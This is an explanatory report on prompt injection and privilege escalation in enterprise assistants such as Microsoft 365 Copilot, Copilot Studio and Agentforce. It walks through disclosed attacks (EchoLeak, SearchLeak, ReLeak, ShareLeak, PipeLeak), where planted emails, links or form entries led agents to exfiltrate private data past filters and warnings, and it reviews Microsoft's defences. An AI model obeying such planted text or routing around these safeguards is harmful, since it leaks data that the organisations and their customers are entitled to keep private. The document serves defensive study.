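# Context contamination and privilege escalation in enterprise AI assistants

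## How workplace assistants get their information and their access rights

An enterprise AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks using an organisation's own email, documents, tickets and databases. It is built around a large language model, which produces text by continuing the text it has received. Widely used products include Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside applications such as Word, Outlook and Teams; Copilot Studio, which Microsoft's customers use to build their own assistants; Salesforce's Agentforce, which companies use largely for sales and customer service; and ServiceNow's Now Assist, which handles IT and staff requests. An assistant that can act by itself, such as by sending a message or changing a record, is called an agent.

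Two security failures arise from this arrangement. In context contamination, content from an untrusted source changes what the assistant does. In privilege escalation, the assistant gives someone access they do not have themselves. The two often occur together, but they have separate causes, and either can occur alone.

### The path of a request

When a purchasing manager asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to "summarise this week's supplier emails", the manager is the invoking user, the person whose request the assistant acts on. The model holds no copy of the mailbox, so Copilot first retrieves the relevant messages through Microsoft Graph, the interface that gives software access to a Microsoft 365 customer's mail, files, calendars and chats. Copilot then adds the messages to the manager's request and sends the combined prompt to the model. Microsoft calls this process grounding. The search covers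 only what the signed-in user may open, so it excludes messages in a colleague's private mailbox.

Everything the model reads when it produces an answer is its context: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the retrieved documents and the results of any tools. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one step of an agent's work as

$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, \mathrm{Tr}_{t-1}, M_t)$$

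Here *f* is the model and *a*ₜ is the action it produces at step *t*, either a message to the user or a call to a tool. The action depends on the user's prompt *p*, the trajectory Tr (every earlier action and its result) and the memory *M*, which holds the developer's instructions, saved preferences and summaries of past conversations. The supplier emails belong to the trajectory because a search returned them. The symbol ~ means that the model samples from a range of possible actions, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

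Once the model has written a plain summary, little work remains, but Copilot still processes the answer before the manager sees it. For this stage, Microsoft lists security, compliance and privacy reviews, further calls to Graph, and command generation.

Suppose the manager also wants the status of each supplier's open orders, which the company keeps in a separate purchasing system. An agent can get this information through a tool call, a short structured request in which the model names a tool and supplies the details it needs. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the context for the next step. This cycle, which Microsoft describes as the agent's orchestration layer, repeats until the agent reaches its goal or a stopping point. A connector is software that lets an agent read from or act in another application. Connectors include servers that use the Model Context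 Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to outside tools and data.

Outsiders' text entered this sequence with the first search. The suppliers wrote the emails, so they are content authors, and anyone else who knows the manager's address can become one. Microsoft says Copilot also draws on files, chats, meetings, web pages and attachments, and people outside the company may have written any of these. A tool result can also contain outside text, for instance when a supplier has filled in the comment field of an order. If the assistant stores such text in its memory, the text can return in a later session. Graph's permission check determines whether the manager may read a message, but not whether the assistant should follow instructions from the person who wrote it.

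### Instructions and data in one stream

Since 2022, security researchers have used the term "prompt injection" for hostile text that overrides a developer's instructions. At first, they generally assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker instead plants instructions in content that the assistant will read later. Its taxonomy covers the means of delivery (a web page that a search retrieves, an email that arrives in an inbox, a passage that a user copies and pastes) and the resulting harms, including data theft, fraud, false summaries and loss of service.

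The demonstrations used Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and a mock assistant that could search, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. Later workplace products had much the same abilities as the mock assistant. The demonstrations showed that planted instructions could steer a model, but did not measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which planted instructions achieve the attacker's goal.

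The weakness comes from how a language model handles its input. The model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts this with a database. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, a visitor enters a database command where the site expects ordinary data, and the database executes it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database engine never interprets it as one. Language models enforce no such separation inside a prompt. Developers can put markers around emails or label them as untrusted, which helps, but only by giving the model another cue for its prediction. *A Lifecycle and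 Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that creates no hard security boundary.

Models can confuse a user's own words with pasted text even when no attacker is involved. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models 300 editing tasks in which a user requests an edit, pastes a text and then adds a casual remark on the next line. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% to 66.7%. Adding a blank line before the remark did not significantly lower the rate in any model. Putting explicit markers around the pasted text lowered it significantly in 19 of the 20, including from 19.0% to 2.0% in Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32.0% to 11.7% in GPT-5.6-sol.

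Remarks that resembled the pasted text were harder to keep out. On 100 coding tasks without markers, Opus absorbed none of the casual remarks but 81% of those written as code comments. Adding an instruction to leave outside text alone reduced detected cases to zero in ten models. However, on one set of 50 coding tasks, Opus returned 16 programs with invalid syntax under that instruction, and none with markers alone. These figures concern the more basic ability to track which words came from where, which current models do imperfectly even when the boundary is marked. They don't show how often a model would obey a planted instruction, because the remarks didn't ask for anything.

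Even if an assistant knew who wrote every piece of text it read, it would still face the difficult task of judging which instructions to follow. Supplier emails are full of legitimate instructions, such as a request to return a signed order by Friday, and a manager who asks for a summary wants those included. Siu and colleagues therefore count an outside instruction as an indirect prompt injection only when the agent follows an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In one of their examples, an agent summarising customer emails obeys a message that orders it to send customer data to an outside address. In another, a user asks a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website, and the recipe gives an oven temperature. That instruction also comes from an unauthenticated source, but following it serves the user's task. Because the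 difference depends on what the user wanted, a filter that examines only wording cannot separate the two cases.

### Three identities an agent may act under

The agent needs access rights to read the mailbox and query the purchasing system. Under delegated access, it acts with the rights of the user who invokes it. In Microsoft's version, the manager signs in, and the agent service exchanges the manager's access token (a digital pass, unrelated to a language model's tokens) for one that carries both the agent's identity and the permissions the manager has delegated. The agent can then open only what the manager could open. Microsoft 365 Copilot follows this principle. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* describes a default setting, called "dynamic user", that follows it too.

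Copilot Studio also allows maker credentials. The maker, the employee who builds and publishes an agent, can connect a tool with their own sign-in, and the agent then uses that stored sign-in for every user. Microsoft warns that this might let end users retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits. It recommends maker credentials for low-risk uses, such as a weather service or a directory of support phone numbers, and user sign-in wherever access must be limited to particular people. Maker credentials are also useful for agents that run on a schedule, because no user is present to sign in.

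A service identity is an account that belongs to the agent or application and has its own access rights. Microsoft offers "agent identities" that can work this way, ServiceNow offers an "AI user", and Salesforce's customer-service agents run as a dedicated agent user. Such an account suits work that no person starts, and it makes logs easier to interpret because they show that an agent, not an employee, made each query.

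The risk is that a user's permission to start an agent does not limit what the agent can access. In ServiceNow, administrators use access control lists to specify which roles may invoke each agent. The platform checks the list against the person who asks, but ServiceNow states explicitly that the list does not determine what the agent can access afterwards. If the agent runs as an AI user, it has that AI user's roles no matter who invoked it. As an example of when to choose an AI user, ServiceNow gives a task that needs higher privileges than the invoking user might have.

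One agent can mix these arrangements, because makers in Copilot Studio configure sign-in separately for each tool. An administrator who wants to know what an agent can reach therefore has to inspect every connection. The usual standard for judging these connections is least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the rights its task needs. For example, an agent that summarises supplier emails needs permission to read a mailbox but not to change payment details.

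### Hardy's compiler and the confused deputy

Programs that hold rights their users lack caused trouble long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, was stored in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about the use of the programming language in a file in SYSX, so the engineers had given it permission to write to files in that directory. The company's billing information was stored there too. A user who knew the name of the billing file gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, and the billing information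 was lost.

The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when written but, as Hardy points out, became wrong when the engineers added the licence. From then on the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and no way to specify which to use for each file. If it had tried to open the billing file on the user's authority, the request would have failed. Banning that one file name would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files.

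The engineers added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and authorises the holder to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability when it wrote the output.

A confused deputy, then, is a program with authority that someone without that authority induces it to use for them. Siu and colleagues state the condition formally for agents. Let *R* be the set of permissions, so that a pair (*s*₁, *s*₂) belongs to *R* when *s*₁ may access *s*₂. An agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

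$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{while} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R$$

Privilege escalation occurs when an assistant uses its own access rights to a resource on behalf of a user who has none. For example, an employee asks an assistant to show everyone's salaries. The employee has signed in properly and makes the request openly, but has no right to the HR database. The assistant does, because it also performs administrative tasks. If it runs the query, it treats its own permission as though it were the employee's.

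Delegated access would prevent this, since the agent would query the database with the employee's rights and the database would reject the query. The condition also excludes cases where permissions are set too broadly. If someone in HR has saved the salary list in a folder that the whole company can open, the employee has the right to read it. An assistant that finds the list makes the careless permission easier to exploit, but it doesn't exceed anyone's access rights.

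Engineers could fix the compiler in the original confused deputy problem, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because no known measure makes it reliably distinguish its user's words from a stranger's. He advises designers to assume that someone will eventually mislead the model, and to use ordinary deterministic software to limit what its output can trigger.

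### Three ways of exceeding someone's rights

A content author can exploit the invoking user's access rights. In the purchasing example, an instruction in one supplier's email might lead the assistant to collect a competitor's prices from the manager's mailbox. The supplier has no right to those prices, but the manager does, and the assistant works with the manager's rights. Delegated access doesn't prevent this, because the assistant opens only documents that the manager may open. To benefit, the attacker must also exfiltrate the data, meaning send it to someone not entitled to it. A tool that sends email is the obvious means, but Greshake and colleagues noted that searches and web page requests can also carry information out, so a tool that appears only to read may still leak data. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, followed this pattern and was zero-click, meaning that the victim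 only had to use the assistant normally.

A user who invokes an agent can also use the rights of the agent or its maker, as the employee does in the salary example. This can happen without any bad intention, as when a colleague asks a sales agent an innocent question and receives figures that only the maker may see. Detecting planted instructions does not prevent this, because none are needed. Delegated access does help, but an organisation that insists on it must either give up agents that run with no user present or set up separate, narrowly limited accounts for them.

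Finally, data can pass between applications by a route that no single permission was meant to allow. For example, an agent that may read a private code repository and post on a public page can copy from the repository to the page, even though each permission serves a reasonable purpose. Siu and colleagues express the violation as a flow from a source *s* to a destination *s*′ where (*s*, *s*′) is not in *R*. Their example is a customer-service agent that loads one customer's account balance and later mentions it to another customer. The agent was entitled to read the balance and to talk to the second customer, so a reviewer who examines its permissions one at a time will find nothing wrong.

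Incidents can combine these patterns. If a stranger's text reaches an agent that runs on maker credentials, the stranger may be able to use the maker's access rights without signing in. Valid credentials also don't show that the user wanted an action. In SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), the engineer Nik Kale describes a hypothetical agent that a user has asked to summarise a PDF. Hidden instructions in the file lead the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. Every credential used is valid, but the user didn't request either action.

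Published accounts of such flaws often include a CVE number and a CVSS score. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one publicly disclosed software flaw in a shared catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10, using factors such as how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much harm can follow.

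Prompt injection is hard to catalogue as a separate, fixable flaw. Microsoft assigned CVE-2026-21520 to an indirect prompt injection in Copilot Studio, which Capsule Security, the firm that coordinated the disclosure, called highly unusual for an agent platform. SC Media notes that the patch closed one exfiltration path but did not fix the underlying confused-deputy problem.

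## EchoLeak and later data leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider steal a company's private data by emailing one of its employees. The theft happened when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot retrieved the email while looking for an answer. The employee didn't have to open the email or click a link. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711 and has a CVSS score of 9.3 out of 10, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration*.

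Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Microsoft made initial repairs in April and completed the fix on its servers in May, and the flaw was disclosed publicly on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* is a case study from George Washington University that takes its technical facts from Aim Labs and adds a comparison with security standards and a set of proposed defences.

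Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak in a real attack. Ravia knew of no affected customers and writes that Microsoft confirmed there were none. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing "concrete data exfiltration in a production AI system", but only researchers carried it out. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, in which the victim clicks a link that carries private data away. EchoLeak needed no click, and it targeted a product with access to a company's mail and files.

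### From an incoming email to an outgoing request

Copilot answers only a company's own employees, so the attacker could not question it directly. However, the attacker could email an employee from any address and so place text where Copilot would look for answers. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA. Its XPIA classifiers, programs trained to detect planted instructions in the content Copilot takes in, should have stopped the email before the model read it, but they missed it. Ravia attributes the failure partly to a shortage of training data, since good collections of real injections are scarce and injections vary enormously in topic, phrasing, tone and language.

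The attack could then proceed only if the user asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email. Search systems of this kind commonly convert each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Microsoft has not published the details of Copilot's search, so Ravia assumes it works this way. If so, an email about one subject will normally be retrieved only for questions on that subject. Aim Labs got its email retrieved for questions on various topics, but Ravia does not say how often. Many such emails might therefore have had no effect, even though the attack was zero-click.

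Once Copilot retrieved the email, its context held both a stranger's text and the company's internal documents, with no safeguard to keep them apart. Reddy and Gujral count this as a breach of least privilege. The model took the text as an instruction, selected private information from elsewhere in the context and put it in its answer. According to Ravia, the attack could expose anything in that context: the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched through Microsoft Graph, and details loaded at the start, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Documents the employee could open but Copilot had not loaded into the context could not leak. But employees ask Copilot about the documents they are working on, so their questions tend to bring in important material.

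Private data in an answer on the employee's own screen has not yet leaked. A web address can carry it out, because a browser that requests an address sends the server the text of that address, including any data added to it. To prevent this, Copilot had an output filter that was meant to remove links to outside sites after the model wrote an answer, but it missed the attacker's link.

A user has to click a link to open it, but a browser loads images automatically when it displays a page. Copilot's content security policy, which tells the browser which domains it may load content from, should have kept these image requests from reaching the attacker's server. This safeguard also failed, and the browser sent out the data as it displayed the answer.

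Copilot normally shows its sources, and a reference to an unfamiliar email might have made the employee suspicious. Aim Labs kept that reference out of the answer. Reddy and Gujral write that the employee would have seen at most a broken link or image, so a company could not have relied on its staff to notice and report the theft.

### A leak within the user's own rights

At no stage did Copilot open anything that the employee could not, so the delegated access that Microsoft describes worked as intended. The notation of Siu and colleagues, in which *R* is the set of permitted pairs, makes the gap visible:

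$$(s_{\text{employee}}, s_{\text{file}}) \in R \qquad (s_{\text{sender}}, s_{\text{file}}) \notin R \qquad (s_{\text{file}}, s_{\text{server}}) \notin R$$

The employee is allowed to read the file, but the sender of the email is not, and the file's contents are not allowed to go to the sender's server. Graph checks only whether the employee can read the file, and it correctly grants access. This check runs before the data is sent anywhere, so it cannot take the destination into account.

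Copilot meets the formal condition for a confused deputy if its user is taken to be the sender, whose instruction it followed, but not if its user is the employee, who had the right to read the file. Ravia takes the first view and compares the email to a program with few rights that uses a more powerful program to reach protected resources. Reddy and Gujral similarly use the term "privilege escalation". On either view, delegated access was already in place and did not prevent the attack.

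Microsoft says the user's permissions limit the damage from an attack, because an attacker who manipulates Copilot can reach only the data that the user can. An attack through a junior employee's Copilot, for example, cannot reach the board's papers unless someone has shared them with that employee. But the limit gives the least protection to directors, lawyers and HR staff, whose ordinary permissions cover the documents an attacker would most want.

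### The term "LLM scope violation"

Aim Labs introduced the term "LLM scope violation" for what happened inside the model. Ravia defines it as instructions from an untrusted input making the model use trusted data elsewhere in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, an email from outside the company directed the model to information from inside it, which an outside email should not be able to do.

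Ravia accepts that EchoLeak is an indirect prompt injection but considers that category too broad to build defences on. He compares it with the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than a region of memory can hold. Engineers gave a separate name, stack overflow, to overflows in the memory where a program keeps track of its function calls. That helped them develop the stack canary, a marker value that reveals the overwriting before an attacker can exploit it. Ravia hopes that a narrower name for this kind of injection will lead to a similarly specific check that runs while the assistant is working.

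Willison thinks EchoLeak comes from the same inability to track the source of text that has always made prompt injection possible, and he sees no new pattern or need for a new term.

Willison is right about the cause, but the term "scope violation" is still useful to defenders. A classifier that examines only the email has only its wording to go on. A scope violation depends on where the instruction came from and where the data came from, and software outside the model could in principle record both. The definition is too broad, though. Suppose a supplier emails to ask when a payment will arrive, an employee asks Copilot to draft a reply, and Copilot looks up the date in an internal document. An outsider's text has led the model to internal data without the employee's explicit consent, yet the employee wanted this help. The lookup becomes a problem only if the information goes to someone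 who isn't entitled to it, so a workable check must also cover the destination. Information-flow designs, which a later section covers, track sources and destinations together.

Aim Security also had something to sell. Ravia's article promotes the company's own guardrails against scope violations and gives no results from testing them.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison's rule of thumb, which he calls the "lethal trifecta", is that a system is open to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to send data out. Copilot met all three conditions because it could read the employee's files and mail, took in an email from a stranger, and produced an answer that made the browser contact a server.

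Aim Labs' research comes close to a controlled test of the rule, because the team tried several versions of the attack that differed mainly in how the data got out. An early version worked only if the employee clicked a link. The researchers then tried images, but the content security policy at first blocked the request. Another version worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's website, and the final one required no action by the employee. Copilot had the same access to private data and the same exposure to outside email throughout, so the difference between a failed attack and a zero-click leak came only from how the data could leave.

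This makes blocking outgoing data an attractive defence. Blocking a request to an unknown server usually doesn't disrupt the employee's work, while the alternatives would make Copilot less useful. It would be an ordinary chatbot without private data, and it could not summarise a supplier's emails if it were cut off from outside content.

However, it is hard to be sure that every route for leaking data has been closed. Microsoft (2025) lists images, clickable links, tools that write to public places, and covert channels. If an outsider can observe some effect of a tool call, a misled model can leak one bit of information by making or not making the call. Checking only the features meant to send data therefore cannot rule out covert channels.

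The trifecta also covers only data theft. Microsoft's list includes other harms that don't require private data to leave the company. For example, a misled assistant can send phishing messages to the user's colleagues, which pass the usual checks for forged email because they come from the user's account. It can also run commands with the user's rights.

### SearchLeak and ReLeak

The trifecta implies that if Copilot could still read both private data and outsiders' text, further leaks were likely whenever someone found another way to send data out. Two groups of researchers reported such leaks in 2026.

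In June, the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), a vulnerability in Copilot Enterprise Search. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details and one-time sign-in codes among the data an attacker could reach. A stolen code could help the attacker get into accounts unconnected to Copilot. The victim had to click one link, but it led to a genuine microsoft.com address, so the common advice to check a link's domain would not have helped.

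The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* describes a prompt injection carried in a link. When the victim clicked it, the link's untrusted text entered Copilot as though the victim had typed it. Barring Copilot from reading outside email would not have protected a company from this attack. The "untrusted content" in Willison's rule therefore has to include the user's own request whenever someone else can fill it in.

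Like EchoLeak, SearchLeak combined an injection with conventional web flaws. According to TechRadar, these were a timing flaw in how Copilot displayed its answers and a flaw in Microsoft's Bing search service that defeated the content security policy. Neither the injection nor either of the two flaws could do much harm alone.

Sources disagree about how serious the combination was. Varonis called it critical. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026), Microsoft scored it 6.5, partly because the victim had to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 because it judged that no user interaction was necessary. TechRadar reported a Microsoft rating of 10. Expert Insights' figures are more credible because they come with an explanation of why they differ.

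The second disclosure came on 3 December from the team that had found EchoLeak, Aim Labs, which had become Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three zero-click attack chains against Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* ("You don't even have to open the email"; Antipov, 2026) reports that each began as EchoLeak had, with an email that Copilot retrieved while handling an ordinary request, and that Copilot again stayed within the user's access rights.

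They differed in how the data left. In CVE-2026-124115, the browser loaded an image in Copilot's answer, and Bing's servers passed the data on to an outside address. Antipov notes that SearchLeak used a similar channel but needed a click. In CVE-2026-124132, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file in the employee's storage, and Microsoft's background processing of that file sent the data out. This happened one to eight minutes after the conversation had ended, whether or not the employee opened the file, so monitoring the chat for suspicious answers would not have caught it. The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-78501, concerned the isolated environment in which Copilot runs code.

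| Case | What the victim did | How data left | Fixed | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Asked Copilot a question | Image in the answer | May 2025 | 9.3 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Clicked a Microsoft link | Request through Bing | By mid-June 2026 | 6.5 or 7.5 |
| ReLeak (CVE-2026-124115) | Asked Copilot a question | Image in the answer, through Bing | 15 November 2026 | Not confirmed |
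| ReLeak (CVE-2026-124132) | Asked Copilot a question | File that Copilot created | 11 November 2026 | Not confirmed |
| ReLeak (CVE-2026-78501) | Asked Copilot a question | Code execution | 17 September 2026 | 8.6 |

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the ReLeak dates. Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the Bing route stayed open for roughly three months or more after Microsoft learned of it. Microsoft had taken about four months to fix EchoLeak. It made all of these fixes on its own servers.

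Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) called ReLeak a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". This is misleading because the attacks were a security company's research, and Microsoft had closed all three routes before anyone published them.

Antipov writes that Cato's researchers directed AI agents that drew up test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempts accordingly. If agents make it easy to look for variants of a known leak, a filter that blocks only the versions its developers have already seen will not work for long. A later section describes tests that measure how filters perform against attackers who adapt to them.

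### Microsoft's layered defence

Microsoft published a general account of its approach to prompt injection in July 2025, a month after the EchoLeak disclosure. It divides defences into those that prevent an injection, those that detect one, and those that limit what a successful one can do. It also distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does.

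Prevention is probabilistic and starts with system prompts, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which are written to discourage it from obeying outside text. Microsoft adds a technique called Spotlighting, which changes the outside text so that the model can recognise it more easily. One form puts randomly chosen markers before and after the text, another inserts a special character throughout it, and a third converts all of it into a simple code that the model can read. In each case, the system prompt includes an instruction not to follow commands in the marked text. These are stronger versions of the markers that helped models in Panthi and colleagues' editing tasks, but they share the same limit, because the model still has to act on them.

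Detection relies on a classifier called Prompt Shields, which Microsoft trains on known injection techniques in several languages and updates as new ones appear. When it detects an injection, the application can block the content, and Microsoft Defender can alert the customer's security team. Microsoft has extended these alerts beyond outside email to injections that reach Copilot through files in SharePoint, its document-sharing service. This layer is also probabilistic, and Microsoft describes the reliable, deterministic detection of indirect prompt injection as an open research problem.

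Microsoft therefore says that it "does not rely on our ability to block all prompt injections" and designs its systems so that a successful one should not harm customers. Like Ravia, it compares prompt injection to memory flaws, where stack canaries and similar protections leave the programming error in place but stop an attacker from using it. In Copilot, Microsoft restricts what the assistant can draw on through permissions and through sensitivity labels that mark documents as confidential. It also uses software to block known ways of sending data out, and it requires people to approve certain actions. When Copilot drafts an email in Outlook, for instance, the user has to send it.

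EchoLeak got through gaps in this last layer. Approval applied to actions such as sending an email, but not to loading an image, which did not look like an action but carried data out just as effectively. The link filter and the content security policy were ordinary deterministic software of the sort that David C recommends. They failed because a deterministic control can still omit cases, and an attack that uses an omitted case works every time. Such controls are still better than relying on the model, because engineers can find the omission, correct it and test the correction.

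### Did the fixes remove the cause?

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk of modern language models and does not claim to have removed the underlying cause, the mixing of instructions and data in one stream. It advises organisations that build such systems to assume injection is inevitable and plan to contain it.

This approach fits Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability, which includes an injection only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. Once engineers block the route by which data leaves, the injection no longer meets that definition, even if the same email can still steer the model. A patched CVE is therefore good evidence that such a route has been closed, but it provides little evidence about whether planted instructions still work.

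Microsoft's response is better judged by whether it closed whole classes of leak routes or only the route in each report. Microsoft says it looks beyond each specific flaw to the general class, including variants. For example, it says that after the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a leak through images, it also blocked other ways out, such as certain untrusted links. The 2026 cases suggest that this work was not thorough enough. Images featured in Rehberger's report and in EchoLeak, and they carried data out again in ReLeak. Bing relayed data in SearchLeak, and within about two months of that fix, Cato reported another route through Bing. The two Bing flaws may have had quite different technical origins, but both used a trusted Microsoft service as a relay, which a review of the whole class should have looked for.

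Faisal connects the leaks involving files and the code environment to abilities that Copilot gained as the product developed, each of which gave data another way out. No repair to the link filter in 2025 could have prevented these leaks. They point to a weakness in how Microsoft assessed new features, since any feature that makes a server fetch an outside address could let data out from the day it launches.

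Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells protection for AI systems and has a reason to say so, but Microsoft assigned CVE numbers to all three flaws and fixed them, which supports the technical findings. Faisal also reports that Microsoft's injection defences failed to block any of the three chains. Microsoft expects some injections to get past these defences, so the more serious problem is that the layer meant to make such failures harmless also failed, in three separate places.

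To address the cause more directly, Reddy and Gujral propose a hard separation between trusted and untrusted content in the prompt, which they argue could have blocked EchoLeak. They suggest wrapping outside text in tags that tell the model to treat it as having no authority. Like Spotlighting, such tags fall short of a hard separation, and Reddy and Gujral report no test of whether the tags would have stopped the attack. Keeping outside email out of the context would be a real separation, and they mention reports that Microsoft's patches added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some situations.

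By August 2026, customers could apply a version of that restriction themselves. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) compares two controls. Defender for Office 365 Plan 2 can stop emails that contain injections before they reach a mailbox, but it relies on another classifier, which can miss some. A data-loss-prevention rule can instead stop Copilot from using any external email, including messages that arrived before the company turned the rule on. Because the rule does not depend on recognising an attack, it would have kept the emails behind EchoLeak and ReLeak out of the context if it worked as intended. It does not block other routes, including the link in SearchLeak and files that outsiders have shared, and it also prevents legitimate uses, such as a purchasing manager asking Copilot to summarise the week's supplier emails.

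## Public web forms that misdirected Copilot Studio and Agentforce agents

Companies often connect agents to web forms to handle customer requests and sales enquiries. Anyone who fills in a public form then becomes an author of content the agent reads. On 15 April 2026, Capsule Security disclosed two such flaws. In ShareLeak, a form entry redirected an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. In PipeLeak, an entry in a sales form redirected a Salesforce Agentforce agent. Both agents emailed customer data to an outsider. EchoLeak had depended on gaps in Copilot's link filter and browser policy to get data out, but these two agents used an email tool they were allowed to use.

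Microsoft treated ShareLeak as a software flaw and assigned it a CVE number. Salesforce reportedly assigned none for PipeLeak and attributed the leak to how a customer had set up the agent.

### ShareLeak

The attack began in an ordinary SharePoint form field, such as the one for comments, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), whose reporter saw Capsule's findings before publication. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) adds that the field was open to the public. Copilot Studio joined the entry to the agent's instructions without checking or cleaning it. The entry was written to look like part of those instructions, and the agent abandoned its original task.

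The agent could read the SharePoint Lists connected to it, which are tables of records. In Capsule's test, they held customers' names, addresses and phone numbers. The agent looked up the records and sent them through Outlook to an address the attacker controlled.

The form entry triggered the agent without a request from any employee, so there was no invoking user whose rights could limit the search. The agent had to run on a stored sign-in or its own account. This makes ShareLeak a clearer case of the confused deputy than EchoLeak, where the classification depends on whether the employee or the sender counts as Copilot's user. In ShareLeak, the only possible user is the person who filled in the form, who had no right to the customer records that the agent was allowed to read.

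Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and fixed it on its own servers on 15 January 2026, so customers had nothing to install. A week later, Microsoft published the CVE record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The record gives the flaw a CVSS score of 7.5 and describes a low-complexity attack that requires no account or user action. It rates the loss of confidentiality as high but lists no harm to the accuracy or availability of data. Microsoft separately rated the flaw's severity "Critical", according to STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026).

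The record has no details of what Microsoft changed. The fix may have separated form entries from instructions, restricted the email tool or only set a filter to recognise Capsule's text. These changes would give very different levels of protection against future attacks.

An earlier case gives some reason to suspect a filter. In July 2025, the security company Zenity described an attack on a Copilot Studio agent it had built to replicate a well-known example from the consultancy McKinsey. An email with planted instructions made the agent reply to the attacker with customer data. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) called the report "sobering reading", although its author is usually suspicious of such claims. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and issued a fix within two months. Zenity wrote in a Cloud Security Alliance article that, judging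 from its tests, the fix seemed to be mainly a classifier that blocked its particular text. Zenity inferred this from outside, but if it was right, the agent still had the same access and the same email tool, which would make Capsule's success against the same platform a few months later unsurprising.

### A warning that did not stop the email

VentureBeat and CSO Online report no successful attack after 15 January, though VentureBeat's headline suggests that data continued to leak after Microsoft's patch. The news site Claw Times wrote that the patch had not fully prevented exfiltration, but the body of VentureBeat's article does not support this. It reports that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's testing, and that the agent sent the data anyway. CSO Online gives the same account of the researchers' findings and mentions the patch as a later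 event.

The narrower claim, that data left despite a warning, is therefore well supported, though both outlets rely on Capsule for it. Neither outlet identifies the mechanism that raised the flag or explains why the agent could continue. The mechanism may have only recorded a warning. Whatever the reason, the test shows that a detector's success rate overstates its protection unless a detection also stops the action.

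A second safeguard, data-loss prevention software, looks for confidential information leaving a company. It let the email through because the agent had sent it with a legitimate Outlook action, which the system treated as authorised. The agent did have permission to send email, but nobody entitled to the customer records had asked for them to be sent.

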